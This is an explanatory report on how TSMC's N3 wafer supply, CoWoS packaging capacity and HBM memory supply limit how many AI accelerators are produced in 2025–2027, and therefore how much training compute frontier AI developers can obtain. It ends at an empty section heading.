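# How packaging and memory bottlenecks determine who gets frontier training compute

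## How an AI accelerator is made and what makes one input the limit

AI accelerators are chip packages that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are the best known. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use hundreds of thousands of them. For most of the time since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, these developers have wanted more accelerators than the industry could make.

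Every accelerator needs a logic die to do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to feed it data, and advanced packaging to join the two. Few companies can supply any of these. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists all three as possible limits on how fast computing power grows, who gets it and at what cost. Whichever runs short first limits how many accelerators can be made in a given year, and the suppliers' choice of customers then largely determines which developers get them.

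### From wafer to data centre

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators and send the designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For nearly all leading accelerators, that foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's manufacturing at the most advanced processes. TSMC builds the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across, and then cuts the wafer into dies. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. Accelerator dies are very large, so one defect wastes a lot of silicon.

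TSMC's N3 family of 3-nanometre manufacturing processes began earning revenue in 2023, mostly from phones and PCs. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how the main accelerator families then moved to N3. Google's TPU v7 was in production during 2025, and Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 followed in 2026. Apple and Qualcomm still use N3 for phones, so Nvidia competes with Apple for the same wafers.

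A logic die can process data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. HBM narrows that gap by stacking dies of DRAM, computers' standard working memory, on a base die that communicates with the processor. Thousands of copper-filled holes, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), run through the stack. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the three companies that make HBM. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on the company's conference talk, says the current generation, HBM4, has more than 20,000 TSVs per stack and a data rate above two terabytes a second, twice that of the previous generation. The TSVs take up room, so HBM needs more wafer area per bit than ordinary DRAM. SK Hynix tests each finished stack before packaging because a bad one would ruin an expensive package.

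The packaging step is CoWoS, short for Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate. SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki* describes the steps. TSMC first makes an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring. It places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on the interposer and bonds them with microscopic bumps, then attaches the assembly to a substrate that connects to the circuit board. The assembly is then encapsulated and tested.

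TSMC's *CoWoS®* page dates volume production of CoWoS to 2012, well before the AI boom. The original version, CoWoS-S, uses a silicon interposer of up to about 2,700 square millimetres, or 3.3 times the area that a lithography machine can expose in one shot (the "reticle"). For bigger packages, TSMC recommends CoWoS-R, which has an interposer of polymer and copper, or CoWoS-L, which embeds small silicon bridges where the wiring must be densest. According to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), TSMC said on its October 2026 earnings call that it had five-reticle packages in volume production and was developing versions of nine and fourteen reticles. Fewer large packages fit on one wafer, so a packaging line that handles the same number of wafers each month produces fewer accelerators as packages get bigger.

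TSMC does roughly 90% of this kind of packaging, according to figures from the market tracker TrendForce cited in *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper on supply-chain chokepoints. TSMC has at times passed work to outside packaging companies (OSATs) such as ASE and Amkor, and Intel sells a rival process called EMIB.

The finished package then goes into a server, alongside general-purpose processors (CPUs), ordinary DRAM and networking chips, and the server goes into a data centre. Most of these data centres belong to hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or to smaller "neoclouds" that mainly rent out accelerators. The rest of the server also uses scarce supplies. Chiam and colleagues note that in Nvidia's Rubin generation, the CPU and the switch chips that link the GPUs also use N3, and that each CPU comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, three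 times as much as before.

### Weeks to make, years to expand

In its model of 2025 supply, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packages them roughly 8 weeks before. The HBM must arrive before packaging starts. For an accelerator that ships on the last day of December, TSMC would make the dies in early September and package them in early November. A memory shortage in November would therefore leave TSMC with unpackaged dies it made two months earlier. With these lags, accelerators shipped in calendar 2025 used wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025. These are rough numbers, and Epoch AI has since used 12 weeks for logic in a quarterly version of the model.

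Expansion takes far longer. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a fab (a chip factory) takes two to three years to build and another one to two to bring up to full output. The clean room, the dust-free hall that houses the machines, has to be built first. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC could not simply start more N3 wafers in 2026 because it lacked clean-room space.

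TSMC's schedule fits that account. In April 2026 it announced N3 production at new fabs in Tainan for the first half of 2027, in Arizona for the second half and in Japan for 2028. By October, 张 reported, the Arizona building was complete, tools were going in and the start date had moved up to the third quarter of 2027. TSMC had added another N3 fab in Tainan, but it will not reach volume production until the first half of 2028.

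A shortage of tools can also delay a fab. In July, on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Wendell Huang said he foresaw no bottlenecks to expansion because TSMC plans well ahead with its tool suppliers. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that three months later the company described equipment supply as still tight.

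Other measures are quicker but add less capacity. TSMC is converting tools from its 5-nanometre lines to N3 and shifting work between fabs, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to run N3 above its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. Some stages of memory production can also expand within months. *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* (권, 2026), in the Korean newspaper ETNews, cited equipment makers who said in November that SK Hynix was discussing orders for tools to bond, cut and inspect HBM4. The company planned to have them running in the first half of 2027. But stacking also requires DRAM dies with TSVs, and SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* identified the tools for making TSVs as the main obstacle to converting ordinary DRAM lines.

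New capacity also has to pass the customer's tests, called qualification. In 2026 SK Hynix had twelve-high HBM4 stacks in production while sixteen-high stacks were still under qualification. Nvidia wanted HBM4 that ran at about 11 gigabits per second on each data pin, which memory makers struggled to reach at acceptable yields. A stack that misses the specification doesn't add to the supply for that accelerator, whatever the factory's nominal capacity. Logic chip designers also commit to a process long before they order wafers. According to TSMC remarks posted on SemiWiki, that work starts at least two to three years in advance, so a designer who finds N3 full cannot take the same design to Samsung or Intel the following month.

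### The smallest input sets the total

For a given design, the inputs combine in fixed proportions. Spare logic dies cannot stand in for missing memory. Output is therefore the smallest of three quantities, less the packages that fail:

**accelerators = packaging yield × min(good logic dies ÷ dies per package, good HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package, packaging slots)**

The number of good logic dies is the number of wafers times the dies per wafer times the die yield. The number of good HBM stacks is the number that pass testing. The number of packaging slots is the number of CoWoS wafers times the packages per wafer. The packaging yield multiplies all three counts because the dies and memory in a failed package are usually lost too.

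In an invented case where every package works, a designer has logic dies for 500,000 accelerators, HBM for 400,000 and packaging for 450,000, so it can ship 400,000. HBM is the binding constraint, the only input whose increase alone would raise output. The table, also invented, shows what happens as supplies change.

| Change from the start | Logic dies for | HBM for | Packaging for | Accelerators | Binding constraint |
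|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 400,000 | 450,000 | 400,000 | HBM |
| Packaging doubles | 500,000 | 400,000 | 900,000 | 400,000 | HBM |
| HBM for 50,000 more | 500,000 | 450,000 | 450,000 | 450,000 | HBM and packaging together |
| HBM for 100,000 more | 500,000 | 500,000 | 450,000 | 450,000 | Packaging |
| HBM and packaging both reach 550,000 | 500,000 | 550,000 | 550,000 | 500,000 | Logic dies |

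The value of one more unit of an input is the extra output it makes possible. At the start, enough HBM for one more accelerator adds one accelerator to output, and one more packaging slot adds nothing. If the design uses eight stacks, a single stack is worth an eighth of an accelerator. This holds only until output reaches 450,000 accelerators. After that, more HBM is useless without more packaging, so a supplier that doubled its HBM output because of the first 50,000 extra accelerators would have wasted most of the money.

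This value can be far above the input's price. If a company has already paid for the dies and the packaging slot, and both are sitting idle, the missing memory is worth nearly the full selling price of an accelerator to it. Akimitsu draws a related distinction between price and availability. When an input's price rises, the cost of the product rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost, so doubling the price of an input that makes up 2% of the cost raises the total by only 2%. If nobody can obtain the input, the product cannot be made at any price. Akimitsu's example is gallium, but the reasoning applies to any part without a substitute.

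Real production doesn't follow the formula exactly. Packaging yield affects output even when memory is the scarce input. With enough HBM for 400,000 accelerators, a packaging yield of 95% gives 380,000, and raising the yield to 97% adds 8,000, while more packaging capacity would add none. Nvidia and AMD also hold inventories of parts, so shipments in one quarter can exceed what that quarter's scarcest input would allow.

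Given time, designers can also change the proportions of inputs in an accelerator. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*, reported in October that Nvidia was reassessing the memory for its coming Rubin Ultra accelerators, and that Samsung and SK Hynix aimed to ship eight-layer HBM4 in the second quarter of 2027. Twenty-four DRAM dies make two twelve-layer stacks or three eight-layer stacks, but each eight-layer stack holds less memory.

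The proportions also differ between designs. Chiam and colleagues calculated that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their N3 wafers for 2026, TSMC could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or about 1.5 million more TPU v7s, but only if memory and packaging were available. A simple count of accelerators can therefore mislead. Analysts often convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a GPU launched in 2022) with the same computing power.

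Suppliers plan around one another. Chiam and colleagues think TSMC sizes its CoWoS packaging capacity with the N3 shortage in mind, since it has no reason to build lines for wafers that will not exist. The gaps between the supplies of different inputs therefore tend to stay narrow, and the limiting input can change within a year or so. Epoch AI places the packaging bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues were naming N3 wafers as the first constraint and memory as the next.

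### From accelerators to training runs

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It equals the number of accelerators, times the peak speed of each, times utilisation (the fraction of that peak the run achieves), times the length of the run. In another invented example, 100,000 accelerators that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days, deliver about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer with half as many accelerators could reach the same total by training for 180 days, or make up part of the difference with better software. So a shortage of accelerators does not reduce model size proportionally.

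In Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, "training compute" covers only the final training run and excludes experiments, which use more compute. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but probably more compute in total, because OpenAI's research and development (R&D) spending on compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Final runs were also the smaller part at the Chinese developer MiniMax, where Epoch AI found that they used about 12% of R&D compute, excluding video models, with a 90% confidence interval of 6% to 24%.

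Developers use the same kinds of accelerators for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's inference spending at $1.8 billion in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and other R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference. A developer short of chips can protect its big training run by cutting experiments or limiting customers' use, while one with fast-growing sales may have to take chips from training to serve customers. Developers cannot always move chips between the two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft serves a developer's model, the developer may not control those accelerators and may be unable to use them for research.

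### Why most capacity figures are estimates

TSMC publishes its revenue by process family, with 3-nanometre wafers bringing in 30% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. It does not publish its packaging capacity, and neither it nor the chip designers disclose yields. To work around these gaps, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue by estimated wafer prices to get a number of wafers, and Nvidia's revenue by estimated chip prices to get a number of chips. For packaging, it takes year-end figures from SemiWiki and TrendForce and draws a straight line between them. It measures HBM in dollars, starting from Micron's statements about the size of the market. It gives each uncertain number a plausible range, samples from all the ranges many times, and reports the median with a 90% interval.

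That interval is only as reliable as the ranges used to calculate it. If SemiWiki and TrendForce have both relied on the same mistaken source for packaging capacity, the interval will be in the wrong place and won't be any wider to reflect the error. Akimitsu gives each figure one of four labels: measured, derived from measured parts, modelled on stated assumptions, or a proxy for something else. Under this scheme, Epoch AI's CoWoS total is modelled, and the dollar value of HBM is a proxy for the number of stacks.

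The other evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. Executives on earnings calls know their own order books, but they are also speaking to investors and customers. Trade newspapers learn of tool orders early, usually from anonymous suppliers. Contract prices and buyers' complaints are evidence of a shortage, but they don't always reveal which input is short. When Wei told analysts in April 2026 that capacity was "very tight", he gave no number of wafers, and he could not promise that there would be enough memory for every extra wafer.

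## What supply estimates show about packaging and leading-edge wafers

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. It inferred that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year. In March 2026 SemiAnalysis argued that the main bottleneck had moved to N3 wafers and that the packaging shortage was easing. Four months later TSMC's chief executive said packaging was holding back his customers. They disagree partly because they counted different things.

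### Epoch AI's estimate for 2025

The estimate of logic wafers starts from TSMC's revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents a later, quarterly version of the estimate, puts TSMC's revenue from 3-nanometre wafers at about $8.0 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. At its central price of $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. It puts TSMC's share of the market at about 90%, so the world total is about 445,000. The price is uncertain. At $17,000 a wafer, the same revenue implies 471,000 TSMC wafers, and at $22,000 it implies 364,000.

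The original version pooled all 3- to 5-nanometre wafers. To allow for the 16-week lag, it counted a third of 2024's output and two thirds of 2025's, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.

Epoch AI estimated a total of 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers for the accelerators sold in 2025, based on capacity of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Micron put the HBM market at $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025, which comes to about $31.6 billion after adjusting for the lag.

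On the demand side, Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators each company sold and adds those in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, because an unsold chip has used up just as much capacity as a sold one. It then converts accelerators into wafers:

**logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (sets of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)**

Suppose a company makes a million accelerators, each wafer holds 25 sets of dies, and 95% of packages work. Epoch AI says die yields at advanced processes typically run from 50% to 85%. At 50% the company needs about 84,000 wafers, and at 85% about 50,000. Estimates of the packaging capacity it needs depend less on yield, because mature CoWoS lines lose only 1% to 5% of packages.

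According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the model samples 10,000 combinations of the uncertain numbers. In some combinations, the four designers use more HBM or CoWoS than the world produced, which is impossible. For 2025 as a whole, this happens in about 5% of combinations for HBM and almost none for CoWoS, so at least the annual totals are mostly consistent with world production.

The quarterly version puts the 2025 shares at slightly different levels, about 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of advanced logic. Outside estimates are fairly close to Epoch AI's. SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC shipped about 1.19 million 3-nanometre wafers in 2025, against Epoch AI's 1.28 million. JP Morgan estimated that AMD used 52,000 CoWoS wafers, against Epoch AI's 55,000. The gap was wider for Google, with JP Morgan at 96,000 and Epoch AI at 81,000, but JP Morgan counted everything ordered by Google's partner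 Broadcom, which may include chips for other customers. Some of these estimates may share sources.

### What a high share proves

To call an input a bottleneck, one needs evidence that its producers were running at full capacity and that customers wanted more. AI accelerators' share of the output doesn't show either. If accelerators were the only product that used CoWoS, their share would be 100% even with half the lines idle. And if accelerators share an input with phones, its production lines can be full even when AI takes a tenth of the output.

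Epoch AI's CoWoS figures divide wafers used by capacity, so they roughly measure how full the packaging lines were. The HBM and logic figures divide by sales instead. Sales exclude memory that nobody made and wafers that nobody ordered, so those shares can't show whether factories were idle.

The evidence for a packaging bottleneck appears strongest in the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% and 99% of CoWoS capacity, respectively. The 99% figure is uncertain because many of the random draws for that quarter put demand above capacity, but even a substantial error would leave packaging lines nearly full.

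From the second quarter of 2025, the four designers' share of packaging capacity fell to between 83% and 86%. Epoch AI thinks the rest was a mixture of capacity used by designers it doesn't track, such as Meta and Microsoft, and new lines that were not yet busy. Meanwhile, the four designers' share of HBM rose, reaching 97% in the last quarter. TSMC still said on its October 2025 earnings call that capacity for both AI wafers and AI packaging was very tight, according to a summary by VectorShift.

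The 10% share of logic is harder to interpret because it pools N3 with the 5-nanometre family, and a chip designed for one cannot use the other. Most accelerators in 2025, including Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, used the 5-nanometre family. The low share does show that accelerator designers could get more wafers by displacing other products. In its May 2026 introduction to the data, Epoch AI called logic a "softer constraint" because AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers for capacity, even though the lines were heavily used. Packaging and HBM had almost no other buyers to outbid, so AI companies had to wait for new capacity.

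### The move to N3

That option shrinks as accelerators take more of the wafers. Chiam and colleagues forecast in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They also expected N3 lines to run above nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. In *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, a forecast from the research firm IDC, Zeng (2026) also described 3-nanometre lines as continuously full. For N3, then, there is evidence of full use as well as a high AI share.

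Epoch AI's 10% and SemiAnalysis' 60% aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. Epoch AI counts only accelerators and includes the 5-nanometre family, while SemiAnalysis counts only N3 but includes the CPUs and networking chips around the accelerators in its "AI" share. The 86% for 2027 reflects both growing AI demand and phone makers moving their newest chips to TSMC's 2-nanometre process, N2, which leaves more N3 for everyone else. Chiam and colleagues think the N3 shortage is speeding up that move.

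Smartphone makers' share is therefore the obvious source of more wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that share at 437,000 N3 wafers for 2026 and calculate what TSMC could make if some of them went to accelerators.

| Share of smartphone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

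The lower row implies about six Rubins or fourteen TPUs per wafer. Six looks low, even with two large dies in each Rubin, because Epoch AI says a wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies. SemiAnalysis's figure may include wafers used for the N3 CPUs and switch chips that Nvidia sells with its GPUs. If it doesn't, the same wafers would yield many more Rubins.

The exercise covers only wafers, but other numbers in Chiam and colleagues' analysis allow a rough estimate of the memory and packaging the extra accelerators would need. A Rubin carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, so 0.7 million of them need about 200 million gigabytes, or 1,600 million gigabits. Chiam and colleagues equate 27,690 million gigabits with nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026, which puts total demand at about 35,000 million. The extra Rubins would thus raise that demand by about 5%. If each CoWoS wafer held ten Rubin packages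 (a round number for illustration), they would also need 70,000 CoWoS wafers, about half a month of TSMC's output at the rate forecasters expect for the end of 2026.

Neither quantity is huge, but someone has to supply both. If the memory makers are sold out, the extra Rubins use HBM that would have gone to other accelerators, so the phone makers give up their wafers for a much smaller gain. The gain is also smaller if phone makers' demand holds up. Chiam and colleagues expected rising memory prices to reduce phone sales in 2026, which would let TSMC move the wafers without breaking any commitments.

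### Was packaging easing?

Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as "tight but easing" because TSMC was planning packaging around the number of N3 wafers it could make, OSATs could take some of the work, and Intel's EMIB offered an alternative. On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked C.C. Wei about competition from EMIB-T, a newer version of Intel's process. Wei replied that TSMC's packaging was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed the competition because it would let customers package more of TSMC's wafers.

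Other reports from the second half of 2026 are closer to Wei's account. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* quotes TrendForce's view that CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Chinese technology site Mydrivers that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would be about 20% in 2026. Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (September 2026) reported that N3, N2 and CoWoS were all in short supply.

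The dates explain some of this, because demand kept rising after March. TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to "slightly above 40%" in July and about 44% in October. But packaging capacity was also growing faster than most forecasters had expected, so a shortage in July means demand exceeded even the higher supply.

The type of packaging probably explains more. Epoch AI cites industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S, the version for smaller packages, were building up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell uses, remained in short supply. Total CoWoS supply can therefore look sufficient even when Nvidia cannot get enough of the type it needs. No public estimate splits 2026 capacity by type, so this is hard to check. On the July call, Wei mentioned another possible cause, a shortage of testers when some customers' products needed more testing. A chip waiting for a tester is held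 up at the back end of production even if the CoWoS line has room.

If TSMC matches packaging to wafers, as SemiAnalysis believes, both can also run out at about the same time. Wei may simply have been polite about a competitor when he welcomed Intel, and an executive who wants customers to keep ordering has little reason to play down a shortage. Still, his welcome was odd if packaging and wafers were in balance, because outside packaging helps TSMC sell wafers only if it has wafers to spare or can take them from other products.

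The strongest reason the two accounts can both be true is that phones use N3 but not CoWoS. On the July call Robert Sanders, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, said he and others assumed that demand for 3-nanometre and smaller processes was 30% to 50% above supply. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". Wafers look scarcer than CoWoS, because TSMC could meet 67% to 77% of wafer demand on Sanders' assumption and about 80% of CoWoS demand on Mydrivers' estimate. But SemiAnalysis says TSMC gives AI customers priority, so phone and PC makers absorb much of the wafer shortage. The CoWoS shortage falls almost entirely on accelerators, so it could limit their output even though it is smaller overall.

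Blackwell's share of shipments is another reason to expect packaging to limit supply in 2026. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell GPUs than Rubins that year. Blackwell doesn't use N3, so an N3 shortage can't directly limit Blackwell production, but a CoWoS-L shortage can. Both forms of relief from the N3 shortage disappear as Nvidia moves to Rubin and AI takes 86% of N3. Packaging was therefore probably still limiting many accelerators in mid-2026, and N3 will probably be the harder limit in 2027.

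TSMC's October statements support the second half of that judgement more than the first. 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that Wei said the gap in wafer supply was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded. According to 박, TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. It based this on its own assessment of demand, after checking customers' finances and the power available to their data centres, so the gap does not just reflect inflated orders.

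### How much CoWoS capacity there is

Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, said in August 2026 that CoWoS capacity had nearly doubled every year for three years (TrendForce, *ASE’s SPIL Breaks Ground on Nearly TWD 100B Plant in Douliu*, 2026). That fits outside analysts' estimates for the end of 2024 and 2025.

Forecasts have been much less steady. In October 2024 TechPowerUp relayed a report that TSMC would reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 100,000 to 120,000 in 2026, or possibly 140,000 to 150,000. The 2025 figure turned out a little high. In mid-2025 the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES expected 88,000 a month at the end of 2026 and thought a shortage that year was unlikely, partly because it expected American export restrictions to cut accelerator sales to China and Nvidia's growth to slow. Later estimates were about 50% higher, but the shortage persisted.

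By July 2026, Mizuho Securities had raised its estimate for 2026 from 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month. 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a repost of a DIGITIMES story, gave over 130,000 for the end of 2026 and a low target of about 200,000 for 2027. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) is the English version of the same story and attributes the number to "market chatter". The only source for 2028 is AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a Taiwanese news report.

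| Date | CoWoS wafers a month | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | SemiWiki, via Epoch AI | Fair: estimate of capacity already in place |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | SemiWiki, via Epoch AI | Fair: matches the 2024 press forecast |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | SemiWiki and TrendForce, via Epoch AI | Fair: a press report from early 2026 gives 75,000–80,000 |
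| End of 2026 | 125,000–140,000 | Zeng, 东方财富网, TrendForce, Mizuho | Moderate: several near-term forecasts, possibly with shared sources |
| End of 2027 | 200,000–220,000 | 东方财富网, TrendForce | Low: suppliers' and investors' expectations, with optimists at 240,000–260,000 |
| 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI | Very low: one second-hand report |

Epoch AI assumes 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026, well below the newer figures. Using that assumption to extend its 2025 calculation into 2026 will make packaging look scarcer than it was.

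The number of accelerators also grows more slowly than the number of wafers, because packages are getting bigger. The 14-reticle package that TSMC plans for 2028 would hold about ten large compute dies and twenty HBM stacks. Jun He put yields above 98% for several AI customers' products, so better yields can't add much, and making more packages will require more packaging lines.

### Ways round TSMC's packaging lines

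Until recently, TSMC kept most of the chip-on-wafer stage of CoWoS in-house. This stage joins the dies and memory to the interposer. ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor have long done the later stage, attaching the interposer to the substrate, under licence from TSMC. They have done little chip-on-wafer work, so when TSMC's capacity for that stage is full, their spare capacity for the later stage does not produce more accelerators.

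That was changing in 2026. TrendForce, citing the Korean newspaper ETNews, reported in August that TSMC had decided to outsource much more chip-on-wafer work, and that OSATs were ordering tools to cut wafers and bond chips. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Outsourcing, Boosting Orders for Korean Post-Processing Equipment Makers* also describes TSMC as outsourcing a significant portion of its core packaging steps. Both reports rely on equipment suppliers, who benefit from talk of large orders. Chen gives a lead time of at least seven to nine months for packaging tools, so tools ordered in August 2026 would arrive between March and May 2027 at the earliest. The OSATs would then have to install them and get their customers' approval.

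AMD and other chip designers have also backed a plan in which TSMC would make the wafers and ship them straight to ASE or SPIL, which would do both stages of packaging. In August, SPIL broke ground on a plant in Douliu, in western Taiwan, that will offer CoWoS and cost nearly 100 billion Taiwan dollars. Its first phase will not open until 2028.

Intel's EMIB embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of using a large interposer. Chiam and colleagues say Google and Amazon are adopting it to different degrees for TPUs and Trainium. EMIB uses Intel's factories, so it adds packaging capacity beyond TSMC's and the OSATs' CoWoS lines, but it is less proven for the largest accelerators. According to 张, an analyst on TSMC's October call asked whether TSMC would step in if a competitor's packaging failed to arrive. Wei did not answer directly, but said his first priority was to get customers'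 products to market.

None of this produces more logic dies. If SemiAnalysis is right about N3, extra packaging at ASE or Intel in 2027 will help only until it clears the backlog of unpackaged wafers.

### More wafers from existing fabs

TSMC can raise N3 output before its new fabs open, mainly by converting 5-nanometre tools. Its revenue suggests that N3 output rose in 2026. Between the second and third quarters, N3 went from 30% to 33% of wafer revenue, while the 5-nanometre family fell from 33% to 28%. Total revenue grew from $40.2 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both quarters, N3 revenue rose by about 28% and 5-nanometre revenue hardly changed. Higher prices or a different mix of products may account for some of the N3 increase.

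Blackwell uses TSMC's 5-nanometre family. When those lines are full, every tool that TSMC moves from them to N3 means fewer Blackwell dies and more Rubins, TPUs or phone chips. A developer waiting for Blackwells may therefore be worse off.

N2 also eases demand for N3 wafers, because phone makers are moving their new chips to it. TSMC said in October that it expected N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. But AI accelerators will soon take up some of that capacity, since AMD's MI400 uses N2 for its main compute dies.

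### New fabs and when they will help

TSMC raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July, and kept that range in October. Wei attributed the increase mainly to rising demand but also to higher tool prices, so part of it buys no extra capacity. TSMC allots 70% to 80% of the budget, or $42–51 billion, to advanced processes. Another 10% to 20%, or $6–13 billion, covers packaging, testing, mask making and other items together.

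TrendForce notes that packaging needs less capital per unit of capacity than wafer fabs do, and that it brought in about 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. The smaller budget therefore doesn't show that TSMC neglects packaging. Wei said TSMC moves money between wafers, packaging and testing depending on where it finds a bottleneck, which makes the budget a poor guide to how many CoWoS lines it will add.

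In October TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction worldwide. Over the next several years it plans 13 fabs for advanced processes and packaging in Taiwan and another five or six abroad. In July it added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, enough for roughly four more fabs, but gave no schedule. It has since begun looking at sites in Texas and is discussing the use of Terafab, a chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any plant it used there. These projects are too early to count towards 2027 supply.

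Packaging plants come into use sooner. TrendForce reported in early 2026 that TSMC was already moving tools into two, AP7 in Chiayi and AP8 in the Southern Taiwan Science Park. Qin and Yang (2026) report in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* that the Chiayi site is becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases.

N3 will take longer. The first of the four new fabs is due to start volume production in the first half of 2027 and the last in 2028. Since a fab then needs one to two years to reach full output, the first would reach it in 2028 or 2029 and the last in 2029 or 2030. During 2027, when SemiAnalysis expects AI to take nearly all of N3, most of the extra wafers will have to come from converted tools and from capacity that phone makers free up by moving to N2.

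## What memory prices and contracts show about HBM

New wafers and packaging lines don't increase the supply of accelerators unless there is HBM to go with them. SK Hynix said in October 2026 that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and that it expected memory to stay short until 2030. Its high prices are good evidence of a shortage now but poor evidence that the shortage will last until 2030, because memory prices were also high shortly before past gluts.

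### Why HBM uses so much capacity

Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. They expected the ratio to approach four as the industry moved to HBM4 in 2026, and to rise further with HBM4E, the next version, in 2027.

Several losses multiply to give that ratio. The TSVs and the wide connection to the processor make each die bigger. HBM dies also go through more processing than ordinary ones, so more of them fail. The dies that pass are then stacked, and one bad die or bond can ruin the whole stack. Suppose (with invented numbers) that HBM takes twice the area per bit, that its dies pass their tests three quarters as often, and that each of twelve layers bonds correctly 99% of the time. About 89% of the stacks then work, and the ratio is 2 ÷ (0.75 × 0.89), or 3.0. If bonding succeeds only 98% of the time, 78% of the stacks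 work and the ratio rises to 3.4.

Higher yields produce more HBM from the same wafers. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, report that SK Hynix's HBM4 yield had passed its planned level by October and that the company had raised its target, though they give no figure.

Chiam and colleagues' estimates imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits that customers want in 2026. At three to four times the wafer area per bit of other DRAM, that 9% would take between 23% and 28% of the wafers. This disproportionate use of wafers is why HBM's growth raises the price of memory in phones and PCs.

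### How much memory an accelerator takes

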